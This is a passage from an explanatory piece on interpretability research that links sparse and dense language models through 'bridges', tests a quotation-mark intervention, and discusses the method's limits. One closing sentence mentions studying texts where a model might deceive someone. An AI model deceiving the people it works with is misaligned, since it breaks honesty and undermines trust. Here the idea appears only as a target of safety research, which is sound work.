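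They tested the idea on a dense model with four layers. They showed the dense and sparse models text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it has for single quotation marks, and translated that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well in a second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

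The bridges show that the two models share some information, but they have the same weakness as SAEs. Any information the bridges fail to carry over stays unexplained, and the sparse model may compute the same prediction differently. For the largest models, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those where a model might deceive someone or refuse a request. That would reduce the computation, but researchers would again have to decide in advance which behaviours to look for.
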